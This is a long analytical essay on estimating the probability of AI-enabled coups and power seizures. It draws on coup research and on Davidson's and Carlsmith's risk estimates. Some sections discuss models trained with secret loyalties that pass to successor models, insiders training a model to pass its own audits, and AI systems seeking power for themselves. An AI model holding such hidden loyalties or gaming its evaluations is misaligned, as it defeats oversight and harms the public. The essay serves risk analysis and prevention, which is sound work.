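# One-Shot and Continuous-Hazard Models of AI-Enabled Power Seizure

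## AI-enabled seizures of power and two ways to estimate their probability

An AI-enabled power seizure is an illegitimate takeover of a state by one person or a small group who rely on advanced AI. It can happen suddenly, with robots replacing the soldiers in a coup, or over years, as an elected leader uses AI to remove checks on their power one by one. Nobody has yet taken a state this way, so we can't estimate the probability from past cases and have to start from a model of how the risk works. In the one-shot model, the arrival of sufficiently powerful AI creates a single opportunity, which somebody either takes or does not. In the continuous-hazard model, the risk is present throughout a dangerous period and accumulates until that period ends.

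### Coups and executive coups

A coup, in the usual sense, is a seizure of state power by soldiers or other members of the elite who use or threaten force. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of how AI could help someone stage a coup, reports more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. In the standard military version, which Davidson described in the AXRP podcast episode *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a senior general sends battalions to occupy important buildings, intimidates likely opponents and announces victory on the radio. The announcement becomes believable because nobody resists.

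In an executive coup, also called a self-coup or autogolpe, a sitting head of government packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law until little constrains their power. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. The old legal order ended at some point in between, but it is hard to say exactly when. Mature democracies almost never have military coups, but Davidson thinks they are less safe from executive coups, and points to the gradual removal of checks and balances in Hungary.

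Because a seizure of power can lack a clear date, anyone estimating its probability first has to decide what counts as the event. Forethought offers a hypothetical case in which a head of state takes personal control of the country's best AI, wins landslide elections with its help, prosecutes opponents selectively, stages a cyberattack and blames a foreign power, and finally dissolves the legislature. Since these steps range from legitimate (winning elections) to illegitimate (dissolving the legislature), two people could agree on every fact and still date the seizure years apart.

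*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, includes tests of whether a gain in power is legitimate: whether someone gains it by methods widely recognised as fair, whether elections, courts and a free press can still check it, and whether the person acts openly. These are matters of degree (plenty of lawful government business is secret), but a coup fails the first test outright.

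People without public office can seize power too. Davidson told AXRP that he takes seriously the risk of a "corporate coup" by the head of an AI company. There is little precedent for this, and the best-known example is the "banana republic", where an American fruit company arranged a military coup in a poor country. The definition excludes cases where an AI system takes power for itself, against the wishes of everyone who built or used it.

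### Why it has taken many people

Even a small coup depends on many people, most of whom only have to do nothing. Davidson's account of this comes from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Suppose most soldiers dislike the government but believe that the rest of the army will defend it. Any soldier who rebels then expects arrest, so nobody rebels, and the belief is self-fulfilling. The plotters therefore need to convince soldiers that the coup has already won. This is why they try to seize the radio station, and why some of them call a meeting of the top commanders, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait to see whether anybody objects. On this account, a tenth of an army can defeat the rest, as long as the rest don't know what one another think.

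Holding on to power takes people as well. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent was so widespread. Large undertakings have also needed large workforces. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. Somebody has to persuade all those people that the work is at least tolerable. Anthropic calls the people needed for an illegitimate power grab its "many hands", and treats their ability to refuse as a natural check on it.

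People can check a ruler's power by refusing to cooperate, but advanced AI could remove that check by doing their work. With enough autonomous weapons, a ruler would not need troops who are willing to fire on a crowd. If AI ran the ministries, there would be no civil servants who might leak an unlawful order or refuse to carry it out, and a general strike would achieve little if machines could do the strikers' jobs. Davidson observes that leaders who want to centralise power have had to invent ideologies and justifications that their followers could rally behind, and loyal AI would remove that need. After the seizure, the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped.

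A partial version of this already exists. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarian rule, finds that AI has brought "a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of mass surveillance. A government that once needed many informers and clerks to watch its population now needs fewer.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), however, predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer run. AI agents lack the loyalty, honour and willingness to sacrifice that strong states have relied on. Hackers can turn them against the state, they may break the law on their own initiative, and the workers they displace become a large body of disaffected citizens. Much of this depends on whether anyone can make AI reliably obedient, which remains an open problem. If nobody can, a ruler who replaces human troops with machines is worse off. Forethought partly agrees,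 noting that a coup that relied on AI systems with hidden aims might succeed only until those systems took power themselves. These arguments are stronger against a long dictatorship than against a seizure of power, since a ruler who lasts only a year has still seized the state. The exception is where fear of disloyal machines stops people from trying at all.

### Three risk factors

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar single out three developments that would make a seizure much easier. The most straightforward is an AI workforce openly loyal to one leader, which requires no hacking or secrecy. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that they obey him. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two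 conflict. This omission could result from carelessness alone, since it is hard to say what a robot army should do in a constitutional crisis where courts, legislature and president disagree about what is legal.

Secret loyalty is the second risk factor. An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve its institution but actually serves someone else. The most likely culprit is the chief executive of a leading AI developer. The executive could replace the company's engineers with obedient AI, then order it to build a successor that is secretly loyal to the executive. Each generation could pass this loyalty to the next until one of them is running military equipment. Researchers had already built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but Forethought judged in April 2025 that this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover.

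Davidson later gave some reasons on the AXRP podcast why secret loyalties might fail. Five years later, an auditor might run a new test on a stored copy of the model and reveal the loyalty. An automated military would also consist of hundreds of different AI systems controlling hundreds of kinds of equipment, and it may be very hard to build them all so that one company's model can secretly command them. A president who publicly demands loyal robots faces neither problem.

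The third risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. If everybody had equally good AI for weapons design, hacking and political strategy, they could hold one another in check, but Forethought expects access to narrow. Rising training costs are reducing the number of developers, and the first developer to automate AI research may pull far ahead of the rest. AI would then replace that company's researchers, leaving only a few executives or officials with access to the best systems. They could use these systems to break into military robots, or to design and manufacture weapons without human staff who might reveal the plan.

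These developments make one another more likely. A president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI strategist can ask it how to get loyal systems into the army. A secretly loyal model can give its master full assistance and everyone else slightly worse assistance, which in effect gives the master exclusive access. Multiplying separate estimates for each development, as if they were independent, would therefore underestimate the chance of all three happening together.

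None of this makes a seizure inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that concentrated power is not enough to establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment would follow. A convincing account also has to explain why the available ways to correct the problem fail. The three risk factors partly explain this by giving reasons why soldiers might not refuse, auditors might not notice and rivals might not keep up, but they do not show that all of these checks would fail in the same place at the same time.

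### The transformative-AI window

The transformative-AI window is the period that starts when AI can decisively help someone seize power and ends when safeguards or a seizure close the opportunity.

The opportunity to seize power with AI depends partly on how capable the AI is. Forethought considers AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and in 2025 described this as far beyond the systems that existed then. The gap has since narrowed. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the hacking abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview prove that AI models are now tools of "global and national strategic consequence".

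The other part is deployment. Open and secret loyalties matter most once armies and ministries run on AI, which could be well after the technology is ready. Exclusive access doesn't depend on such deployment, since an executive with automated factories could build a drone force from nothing. So the window may open earlier for some people than for others. It may also open abruptly, because if AI takes over AI research, the various dangerous capabilities could arrive at around the same time. Amodei fears "a surprise seizure of power" for much the same reason.

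80,000 Hours lists several ways power could stay distributed by default. Automated AI research might stall quickly and let those behind catch up, or commercial competition might keep the best models available to everyone.

The proposals for preventing this mostly aim to make seizing power depend on many people's cooperation again. Legislators could forbid any single official to command enough military AI for a coup. Armed forces could buy from several developers, and Davidson suggested on AXRP that one company's AI might control a robot while another company's AI could shut it down. Amodei wants autonomous weapons to be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. Davidson said on a Future of Life Institute podcast that he hoped a layer of AI would already be "maintaining balance of power" by the time progress becomes very fast.

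A successful seizure can also close the window for further attempts, because a ruler whose police, army and workforce are all loyal machines may leave nobody else able to take power. A failed attempt may leave the window open. Safeguards can close it, but a determined leader could remove some of them and reopen it. Nobody knows whether the window will stay open for a few months or several decades.

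### One operation, or a house on a flood plain

A patient who has an operation with a one-in-fifty risk of death faces that risk only once, however long they live afterward. A family living on a flood plain is exposed to the risk of flooding every year. If the chance of a flood is one in a hundred each year, the chance of at least one flood over thirty years is about one in four, and the cumulative chance keeps rising for as long as the family stays.

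The one-in-fifty figure is a probability, a number between zero and one that is complete on its own. The flood figure is meaningful only with "per year" attached, which in effect makes it a rate. Rates relate to probabilities roughly as speed relates to distance. To work out how far a car travelling at sixty kilometres an hour will go, we also need to know how long it will drive. Statisticians call such a rate a hazard, meaning the rate at which an event happens at a given moment, given that it has not happened yet.

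The one-shot model treats the transformative-AI window as a single event and multiplies the chance that someone attempts a seizure by the chance that the attempt succeeds. The hazard model treats the window as a period of continuing risk and calculates the cumulative probability of a seizure from a hazard rate and the length of the window.

The same estimate can be read as a one-shot probability or as the result of a continuous hazard. When AXRP asked Davidson how likely an AI-enabled coup is in the United States, he said 10% and called the number "very made up". He reached it from two steps at about 40% each, roughly that somebody in charge of a leading AI company decides to do something egregious and that it works. (Two such steps multiply to 16%, and he added that the company route and the government route should perhaps be summed, which would raise the figure further.) This calculation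 is one-shot and doesn't mention time. But the episode description of The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence, w/ Tom Davidson* gives a similar number, 10% "over the next 30 years". If the 10% belongs to a single opportunity that then passes, the following thirty years add no risk. If it built up at a steady rate, the total over sixty years is 19%.

"One-shot" and "continuous hazard" are labels for two modelling habits, not organised schools, and the same person may well use both in one conversation. Both require some view of who would try to seize power and who could succeed, which research on coups separates into disposition and ability. When the two models give different answers, and which of them fits this danger, depends largely on how long the opportunity lasts and whether someone who passes it up will get another.

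## Disposition and ability in research on coups

In 1962 the British political scientist Samuel Finer published *The Man on Horseback*, a study of armies that interfere in politics. As *On Horseback for How Much Longer?* (2014) recounts, Finer examined the military's disposition to intervene and its opportunities to do so, both of which an army needed. The motives could be emotional. The Egyptian army, for example, acted out of nationalism, resentment of the upper class, and humiliation at its defeat in Palestine. Professional habits and a tradition of civilian rule could restrain such feelings.

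Opportunity is a loose term that covers a weak government, a national crisis and a badly guarded palace. Powell's doctoral dissertation, *Coups and Conflict* (2012), uses two narrower terms from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Disposition is the willingness to try to seize power among people in a position to do so. Ability is their capacity to organise an attempt and make it succeed. If an officer has already decided to rebel, a pay rise comes too late to change that disposition, but a rival armed force around the palace still limits the officer's ability to succeed.

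Powell shows that motive, the usual explanation commentators give for coups, does little to explain why they happen in some countries and not others. Soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras in 2009 after he tried to abolish presidential term limits, and in 2010 soldiers in Niger removed President Mamadou Tandja, who had abolished them. Within a few years of these coups, Ecuador loosened its term limit and Nicaragua, Chad and Algeria dropped theirs, but the leaders of all four stayed in office.

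Purges are hard to classify because they affect both disposition and ability, and can raise disposition in some officers while lowering it in others. A leader who replaces suspect officers with loyal ones lowers the army's disposition to rebel. The loyal replacements are often less competent, so the army also becomes less able to do anything complicated, including a coup. But officers who have lost their jobs, or expect to, have a new grievance that can make them more disposed to rebel. Powell's example is Kenya, where President Daniel arap Moi filled the military with members of his own Kalenjin group. In 1982 the air force, still mostly Luo and Kikuyu, attempted a bloody coup, which failed.

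Powell tried two measures of purging: falls in troop numbers over three years, and the demotion of ethnic groups from political power. Neither had a clear effect on whether coups happened or whether they succeeded. Purging may have had opposing effects that cancelled out, but the measures are also crude. The United States, for example, shrank its army after the Cold War for reasons unrelated to coups.

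### Selection

Recorded coups are a biased sample, because plotters choose whether to try. Suppose ten groups of officers want power. Five of them would succeed 70% of the time and the other five only 10% of the time. If only the strong groups try, the recorded success rate is 70%, although the average group would succeed 40% of the time. Now suppose that a new palace guard leaves three of the strong groups with no chance of success, so they do not try either. The two that do try still succeed 70% of the time. Anyone who looked only at success rates would conclude that the guard had no effect, when it had deterred three of the five groups that would otherwise have tried.

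Recorded coup attempts are mostly those the plotters expected to succeed, and this selection effect means their success rate is not that of a random attempt. Capozza's *When Coups Win* goes further and argues that the recorded success rate measures only how much risk plotters will accept, not anything about the regimes they attack. This would explain why the rate stays near one-half even when attempts become much rarer.

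Powell's answer to the problem was to estimate attempts and outcomes together. He did this in an article, *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), with a global sample from 1961 to 2000, and in the dissertation, which covers 151 states and runs to 2008. The method is a version of one by the economist James Heckman, and in outline it has two equations:

A* = βx + u

S* = γz + v

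An attempt takes place in a given country and year if A* is above zero. The term x stands for measured features of the country, such as spending on soldiers, and β for how much they matter. Likewise, an attempt succeeds if S* is above zero, with z and γ in place of x and β, but we observe success or failure only where somebody made an attempt. The terms u and v stand for unmeasured factors, such as a popular general with a grudge. The method allows u and v to be correlated, so Powell can separate the effect of a palace guard from that of any unmeasured factors that both cause attempts and help them succeed.

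The dissertation uses almost the same variables in both equations, which is a technical weakness. Statisticians prefer to include at least one variable that affects attempts but not outcomes, because otherwise the correction depends heavily on assumptions about the shape of u and v. Also, although Powell's text describes the joint method, the notes under the results call the models logistic regressions, a simpler technique that doesn't by itself link the two stages. I therefore don't put much weight on the second decimal place of any estimate below.

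### What Powell found

For resources, Powell used military spending per soldier and the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers. For counterbalancing, which means setting other armed forces against the regular army, he used the paramilitary share of all armed personnel, the number of separate forces able to fight on the ground, and a combined score from earlier research. The table gives the dissertation's results, mostly for a move from the 20th to the 80th percentile of each measure. (Powell doesn't state the range for the number of ground forces.)

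| Measure | Chance of an attempt in a year | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Spending per soldier | Falls from 3.3% to 1.9% | Falls |
| Armoured vehicles per 100 soldiers | Falls by 31% | No clear change |
| Paramilitary share of personnel | No clear change | Falls by 31% |
| Number of ground forces | No clear change | Falls from 77% to 22% |
| Combined counterbalancing score | No clear change | Falls from 69% to 36% |

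The estimated drops in success are large but come from few cases: 231 for the paramilitary share, 141 for the number of ground forces and 83 for the combined score. All three are statistically significant only at the loosest conventional level. The link between spending per soldier and coup attempts is firmer, and it holds in every version of the model that includes spending. The yearly chance of an attempt falls from 6.4% for the lowest spenders to 0.8% for the highest.

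In the article, Powell concludes that both strategies are "effective deterrents of coup activity". Deterrence normally means fewer attempts, and the dissertation supports this for resources but not for counterbalancing, which made attempts more likely to fail but not noticeably rarer. The two versions differ on how counterbalancing helps rulers survive, but they agree that it does, that better-funded armies attempt fewer coups, and that the military's characteristics matter more than the economy. Like the dissertation, the later *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* (Duck of Minerva, 2021) attributes the benefit of counterbalancing to a lower success rate.

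Guards may still deter coup attempts. If rulers create guards because their armies are restless, countries with many guards will tend to be ones that were already prone to attempts, and this can hide a deterrent effect. Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire, for example, began by professionalising his army, but came to fear it after his generals forced him to dismiss a prime minister in 1966. By 1980 Zaire ranked in the top tenth of the world on two measures of counterbalancing.

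The evidence for the claim about the economy is weaker. In *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016) tested 66 proposed causes in more than three million variations of a statistical model, and slow economic growth was among the few that held up. Powell found no effect of growth on coup attempts, but he did find an effect of national wealth when he left out spending per soldier. This suggests that rich countries are safer partly because they can afford to keep their soldiers happy.

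### Money, weapons and whose ability

Giving a military more resources can make its officers less willing to attempt a coup but more able to carry one out. A well-paid officer has less to gain from a coup and more to lose if it fails, but the same budget buys training, vehicles and weapons that would help if the officer rebelled anyway. In his article, Powell predicted fewer attempts but a better chance of success. The second prediction failed in the dissertation, where higher spending per soldier was associated with less success and extra vehicles made no clear difference. Powell's explanation is that a plotter in a contented army has to face other contented soldiers, who have good reason to resist.

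The effect of military spending also depends on what it buys. Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues (2022) point out in *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* that most military spending in sub-Saharan Africa goes on salaries and allowances, which make soldiers happier without making them much stronger. Training may instead make them stronger without making them happier. War on the Rocks' *Training the Man on Horseback* links American training of foreign armies to more attempted and successful coups in countries with few civilian institutions to balance the military. Amadou Sanogo, who led the 2012 coup in Mali, had received American training.

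Buying robots makes a government's military stronger but not more content, because robots have no wages to protect. The disposition of the few people who command the robots is then what matters.

These few people may not appear in Powell's data, because his definition of a coup requires members of the military or state elite to try to unseat the sitting head of government. This leaves out executive coups and any attempt led by the head of a private company. An estimate of ability also has to specify whose ability it is, because counterbalancing can affect potential plotters differently. A presidential guard that lowers the generals' ability to remove the president may raise the president's ability to ignore the courts in an executive coup. Similarly, Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found that the best way to prevent a military coup in the Middle East and North Africa depended on whether senior or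 lower-ranking officers were plotting it.

### Ability as belief

In *Seizing Power*, Singh regards soldiers' beliefs about who will win as decisive in a coup, and counts of guards and tanks leave these beliefs out. He sees coups as coordination games, in which each person wants to do whatever the others are doing. His evidence comes from 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* contrasts this theory with two more familiar ones. If coups were battles, the side with more firepower would win, and if they were elections, the more popular side would.

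A small calculation shows why popularity matters so little. Suppose a soldier loses ten points for ending up on the losing side and gains one for backing the side they prefer. A soldier who likes the government will join the coup if they think its chance of winning is above 55%, and one who dislikes the government will join if they think it is above 45%. The two behave differently only when they think the chance is between those figures. If plotters can persuade the army that the coup has an 80% chance, soldiers of both kinds will join, making it much more likely to succeed.

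Singh calls this persuasion "making a fact". Australian Outlook notes in a review of the book that the rank of the plotters correlates strongly with success. Persuasion helps to explain why, since other officers have reason to believe a general who announces that the army has changed sides. Force still matters, partly because tanks outside the parliament make the announcement more convincing.

The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* objects that Singh puts too much weight on control of information, since several coups have failed even though the plotters took over national broadcasting. This happened in Turkey in 2016. Choulis and colleagues report that the sight of armoured vehicles in Istanbul alerted the government's supporters, who quickly organised resistance, and that civilians kept many tanks from leaving military bases by blocking the gates. Visible resistance can reverse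 a shift in expectations that a broadcast has started. This is a stronger objection to the importance of broadcasting than to the idea that a coup is a coordination game.

### When machines replace the soldiers

A robot that follows its instructions doesn't choose a side based on what other robots will do or the risk of losing, so a false announcement of victory won't make it switch. For the automated part of an army, the ability to carry out a coup therefore depends much less on beliefs about who will win and much more on who controls the instructions.

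This could make a coup easier. Davidson told AXRP that secret loyalty in 10% of the machines might be enough, provided the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Plotters who rely on human soldiers have to produce that inaction on the day, by bluffing. With machines, well-meaning designers could have built it in years earlier, because telling a robot to stand down when the law is unclear sounds cautious. Plotters who controlled the machines might also be able to test their obedience beforehand, whereas those who recruit officers in secret can't be sure how many will turn up.

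Military automation could also make a coup harder. If the machines reliably defended the constitution, a general could not win them over by claiming that everyone else had already defected. Unless automation is complete, some people also remain, such as operators, police, and technicians who can switch the machines off. They still have to guess who will win, so Singh's coordination game still applies, but with fewer players.

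The closest historical evidence concerns tanks. Choulis and colleagues studied armoured vehicles per soldier and coup attempts from 1979 to 2019. As that ratio rose from zero to the 75th percentile of their observations, the yearly chance of an attempt fell from 3.5% to 1.8%. They controlled for military spending, so a bigger budget is unlikely to be the whole explanation. They argue that heavy weapons make a failed coup bloodier. If two armoured units fight in the capital, soldiers will kill others from their own army, which officers badly want to avoid. Tanks are also conspicuous and usually based outside the city.

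This trend should not be extended to robots, because much of the deterrent in this explanation comes from what might happen to tank crews on both sides. Robots fighting robots could wreck a city centre without killing any soldiers. A column of large machines might still risk detection, but an order sent to machines already guarding the palace hardly would.

### Quiet countries

*Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (Belkin and Schofer, 2003) separates a country's underlying risk of a coup from the events that trigger one and from the measures a ruler takes to prevent one. It measures the underlying risk by the strength of civil society, the legitimacy of the government and the record of past coups. Counting coups alone can miss this risk, because high-risk countries may have as few coups as low-risk ones. A country may have had no coups because its government is legitimate and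 its civic groups are strong, so hardly anyone wants one, or because the many officers who want one can't get past the ruler's guards. The record is the same in both cases, a problem known as observational equivalence.

Similarly, Powell found that the yearly chance of a coup attempt was 5.8% in countries midway between democracy and autocracy, but only 1.1% at either extreme. Generals in full democracies and complete dictatorships are unlikely to be equally content, even though coup attempts are equally rare in both. Powell credits both patronage and armed counterweights for keeping Mobutu in power for over thirty years, but we can't tell from Mobutu's survival alone how much each contributed.

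A past coup is more informative than a quiet record, but it too can reflect both disposition and ability. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup* observes that an earlier coup signals disposition and also creates opportunity, by showing future plotters that a coup can work. Powell estimates a 38% chance of an attempt in the year after a coup, falling to about 5% after ten quiet years. The risk may fall because potential plotters become less willing to attempt a coup, or because the new ruler becomes better protected.

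How much AI raises the risk of a power seizure depends on whether leaders have so far been unwilling or unable to seize power. Suppose a seizure requires a leader who is both willing and able. In one country, the chance that the leader is willing is 90% and the chance that the leader is able is 1%. In another, the chances are 1% and 90%. If willingness and ability are independent, each country has a 0.9% chance of having a leader who is both, and their histories would look much the same. If AI then raised the chance of ability to 90% in both countries, the chance of having a leader who is both would rise to 81% in the first and stay at 0.9% in the second.

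In practice, willingness depends partly on ability. A president may never have thought seriously about a coup because the generals would refuse. Once the army can no longer refuse, the president may start to consider one seriously, and an estimate of disposition that was accurate before AI would then be too low. The absence of coup attempts is good evidence of unwillingness only where somebody clearly had the means to seize power and knew it.

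## The one-shot model: chance of attempt times chance of success

The one-shot model gives disposition and ability one number each and multiplies them. It also needs a number for the chance that AI ever puts anyone in a position to seize power at all. In full:

P(seizure) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt | opportunity) × P(success | attempt)

The vertical bar means "given". If there is an 80% chance that the opportunity arises, a 25% chance that somebody then takes it and a 50% chance that the attempt works, the chance of a seizure is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5, or 10%.

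The product of these chances is exactly the chance of a seizure, because nobody can succeed without trying or try without an opportunity. The model's assumptions come from treating each factor as a one-time event.

The model first assumes a definite opportunity, which either arises or doesn't. This fits reasonably well when a chief executive wants to train a secret loyalty into an AI system, because the attempt fails below some level of capability and may work above it. The executive may not know until quite late whether the company has reached that level. The assumption fits less well when a president brings loyal AI into one ministry after another.

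The one-shot model also assumes a single decision. This again suits the executive, who has to choose at some point whether to give the order. But Davidson's president, who already commands loyal military drones, would probably use no more force than necessary. The president ignores the courts a little more each year, has the drones clear a protest, and dismisses or jails officials who refuse to go along. This may take dozens of decisions, and the president could stop after any of them.

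Finally, the outcome has to settle the matter. A success may well do so, but it is less obvious that a failure would.

### Davidson's 10%

In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (August 2025), Filan asked Davidson why he put the figure for the United States at 10% rather than higher or lower. Davidson began by saying that a very small number of companies will likely develop superintelligent AI. He thought the government could take a lot of control over it if it tried, but that otherwise power would stay with the companies, whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also thought those executives would probably want somewhat more power than they have. He gave the example of Elon Musk, who he said was altering the chatbot Grok's instructions to make it promote political views Musk liked.

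His doubts were about the two steps he put at 40%, the executive's decision to try and the success of the attempt. An executive might be unwilling to order a secret loyalty, or the world might have put checks in place by the time it becomes possible. Success would require getting the loyalty into military equipment and being confident that the AI has no hidden aims of its own.

Davidson never put a number on the likely conditions, so the figure here is a reconstruction. To bring the 16% from the two doubtful steps down to 10%, the likely conditions would need a joint probability of about 63%, which is a reasonable reading of "fairly likely". In the formula, opportunity is then 63%, and attempt and success are 40% each. He may instead have simply rounded down, since he only wanted a "rough range".

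The result is sensitive to the two doubtful steps. If both were 30% instead of 40%, the reconstructed total would be 6%, and if both were 50%, it would be 16%. Nobody can tell 30% from 50% by introspection, so the 10% is best read as between 5% and 20%.

The steps also don't correspond exactly to disposition and ability. Davidson's 40% for the decision covers both an executive's scruples and the chance that safeguards are in place in time. Suppose there is an 80% chance that no effective checks exist when an executive decides, and a 50% chance that an executive who faces none would go ahead. Multiplying these gives Davidson's 40%. Reading that figure as disposition alone understates executives' willingness, and then applying a separate discount for safeguards counts them twice.

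Few other people have published a number for this risk. Forethought's report calls the danger "significant" and says that countermeasures could reduce it to very low levels. 80,000 Hours ranks AI-enabled power concentration "among the most pressing issues in the world". A 2026 forum post, *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos makes some paths to a coup more plausible, mainly because fewer people are now needed to cause targeted disruption. In the one-shot formula, this would raise the chance of an opportunity or of success without changing disposition, but the argument doesn't provide a starting estimate to adjust.

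Davidson compared countries and thinks that China and Russia are at very large risk of an executive coup "in the fullness of time", because their leaders have already completed at least the first half of the steps. He gave no percentage, and one would be hard to interpret. A takeover of an already autocratic state might only cement the existing system, and forecasters would have to agree on whether that counts.

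### Adding up the routes

Suppose the company route and the government route, which Davidson thought of adding together, each had a 10% chance. Adding them would give 20%. If the two are independent, the chance that neither succeeds is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%.

The missing percentage point is the chance that both routes would work, which addition counts twice. The error is trivial here, but it grows with the number of routes. Adding up ten independent routes at 10% each gives 100%, while the true chance that at least one works is 65%. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*, a forum post by TFD, notes that people rarely add up long lists of routes. More often they say that a danger could come about in many ways and leave the listener to overestimate the total.

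Addition is exact only when the events exclude each other. A president can't seize a state that a chief executive has already taken, so the chances of these two routes can be added if each figure is the chance that the route succeeds first. Suppose two independent routes would each have a 10% chance on their own and are equally likely to come first. Each then has a 9.5% chance of being the one that takes the state, and adding these gives the correct total of 19%.

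Routes also tend to share causes. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives a lower bound: when any one of several conditions is enough for a disaster, the disaster is at least as probable as the most probable condition. For two routes with a 10% chance each, the chance that at least one works is between 10%, if they always work in the same circumstances, and 20%, if they never do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the law places no limits on military AI, that each route would then independently have a 50% chance of working, and that neither could work otherwise. Each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is 15%.

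Dependence between the routes can also raise the total. If the government took over the leading AI companies, a seizure through the companies would become much less likely and one through the government more likely, so the total would move closer to 20%. All of these corrections are small compared with the uncertainty in the 10% estimate. Davidson's instinct to go higher was sound if his original 10% covered only one route. His description of the doubtful steps suggests that it did, since both involve company executives and secret loyalties.

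The same caution applies to adding the probabilities of different kinds of catastrophe. Davidson's rough probability that AI takes power for itself is also about 10%, but the combined risk isn't simply 20%. Readers commenting on Forethought's report debated whether a successful coup would remove much of the later risk from AI. Both catastrophes would happen if the plotters relied on AI that later turned on them.

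### More than one person with the chance

Forethought names the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Filan asked whether AI safety staff might also be in an excellent position to do it. Davidson thought that the people who run the last stages of training, which give a model its personality and goals, would be better placed because they could add a stage without reporting it. If they could also read the code for the model's tests, they could train it to pass and would not need help from the colleagues who test it. The number of people who have the opportunity depends partly on how a company divides up access to its own systems.

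If n people each have a chance a of attempting and a chance s of succeeding, and they act independently, the formula becomes:

P(seizure) = P(opportunity) × [1 − (1 − a × s)ⁿ]

If the opportunity has the 63% probability from the reconstruction, and each person has a 10% chance of trying and a 40% chance of succeeding if they try, the probability of a seizure is 2.5% with one such person and 11.5% with five. The chance that at least one of the five tries is 41%, almost exactly Davidson's 40% for the decision. His estimate is for whether "a key company executive" will act "at any point", which covers several people and a stretch of time, so it is compatible with most executives never being willing to try.

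But more contenders do not necessarily mean more danger, because they also get in one another's way. Forethought expects a significantly higher risk if only one project is developing frontier AI. Davidson thinks that even two companies would help a lot, since each could use its AI to audit the other's for secret loyalties. In the example above, five people would be no more dangerous than one if competition reduced each person's chance of success from 40% to about 8%. Whether rivals obstruct one another that much is an empirical question. The answer may differ between routes, since two companies can audit each other's models, while a second general with a robot army may only add another person who could stage a coup.

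### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known calculation of this type is about AI systems that take power for themselves. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith split that danger into six steps, estimated the chance of each given all the earlier ones, and multiplied the estimates. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation where he worked, later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to put the same questions to superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023).

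| Step by 2070, given the earlier steps | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would seek power against their makers' wishes are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
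| Some of these systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 40% |
| Product | About 5% | About 0.2% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. None of these figures estimates the risk of AI-enabled power seizure, because he explicitly left out cases where AI gives power to the wrong humans, but a model of that risk can use the same structure. If we group his first three steps as the opportunity, and treat the fourth as the attempt and the fifth as success, his calculation becomes 21% × 65% × 40%, followed by a judgement about how bad the result would be. A model of power seizure can leave out that judgement, because whether someone has seized the state doesn't depend on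 how good or bad the resulting future is.

Splitting the question into steps did little to narrow the range of answers. Carlsmith's own low and high estimates for the steps gave products from about 1% to about 40%. Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter, estimated the steps before looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. Nate Soares, a far more pessimistic researcher, used a shortened three-step version in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) and assigned the steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a product of 77%.

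The steps are more useful for locating a disagreement. The superforecasters gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith did to the first three steps, which are that the dangerous systems would be possible, wanted and hard to make safe. But they gave only a 5% chance that trillion-dollar damage would grow into the loss of human control, while he gave 40%. Comparing only the overall estimates, 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for Carlsmith, would have hidden this. For a power seizure, it would be similarly useful to know whether a sceptic doubts that executives would try or that robots would obey them.

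Carlsmith's estimate also depends on a deadline, even though he multiplies the probabilities of steps and uses no rate. He notes that dates later than 2070 would raise his numbers. The estimate Davidson gave Filan has no deadline.

### Do long chains make risks look too small?

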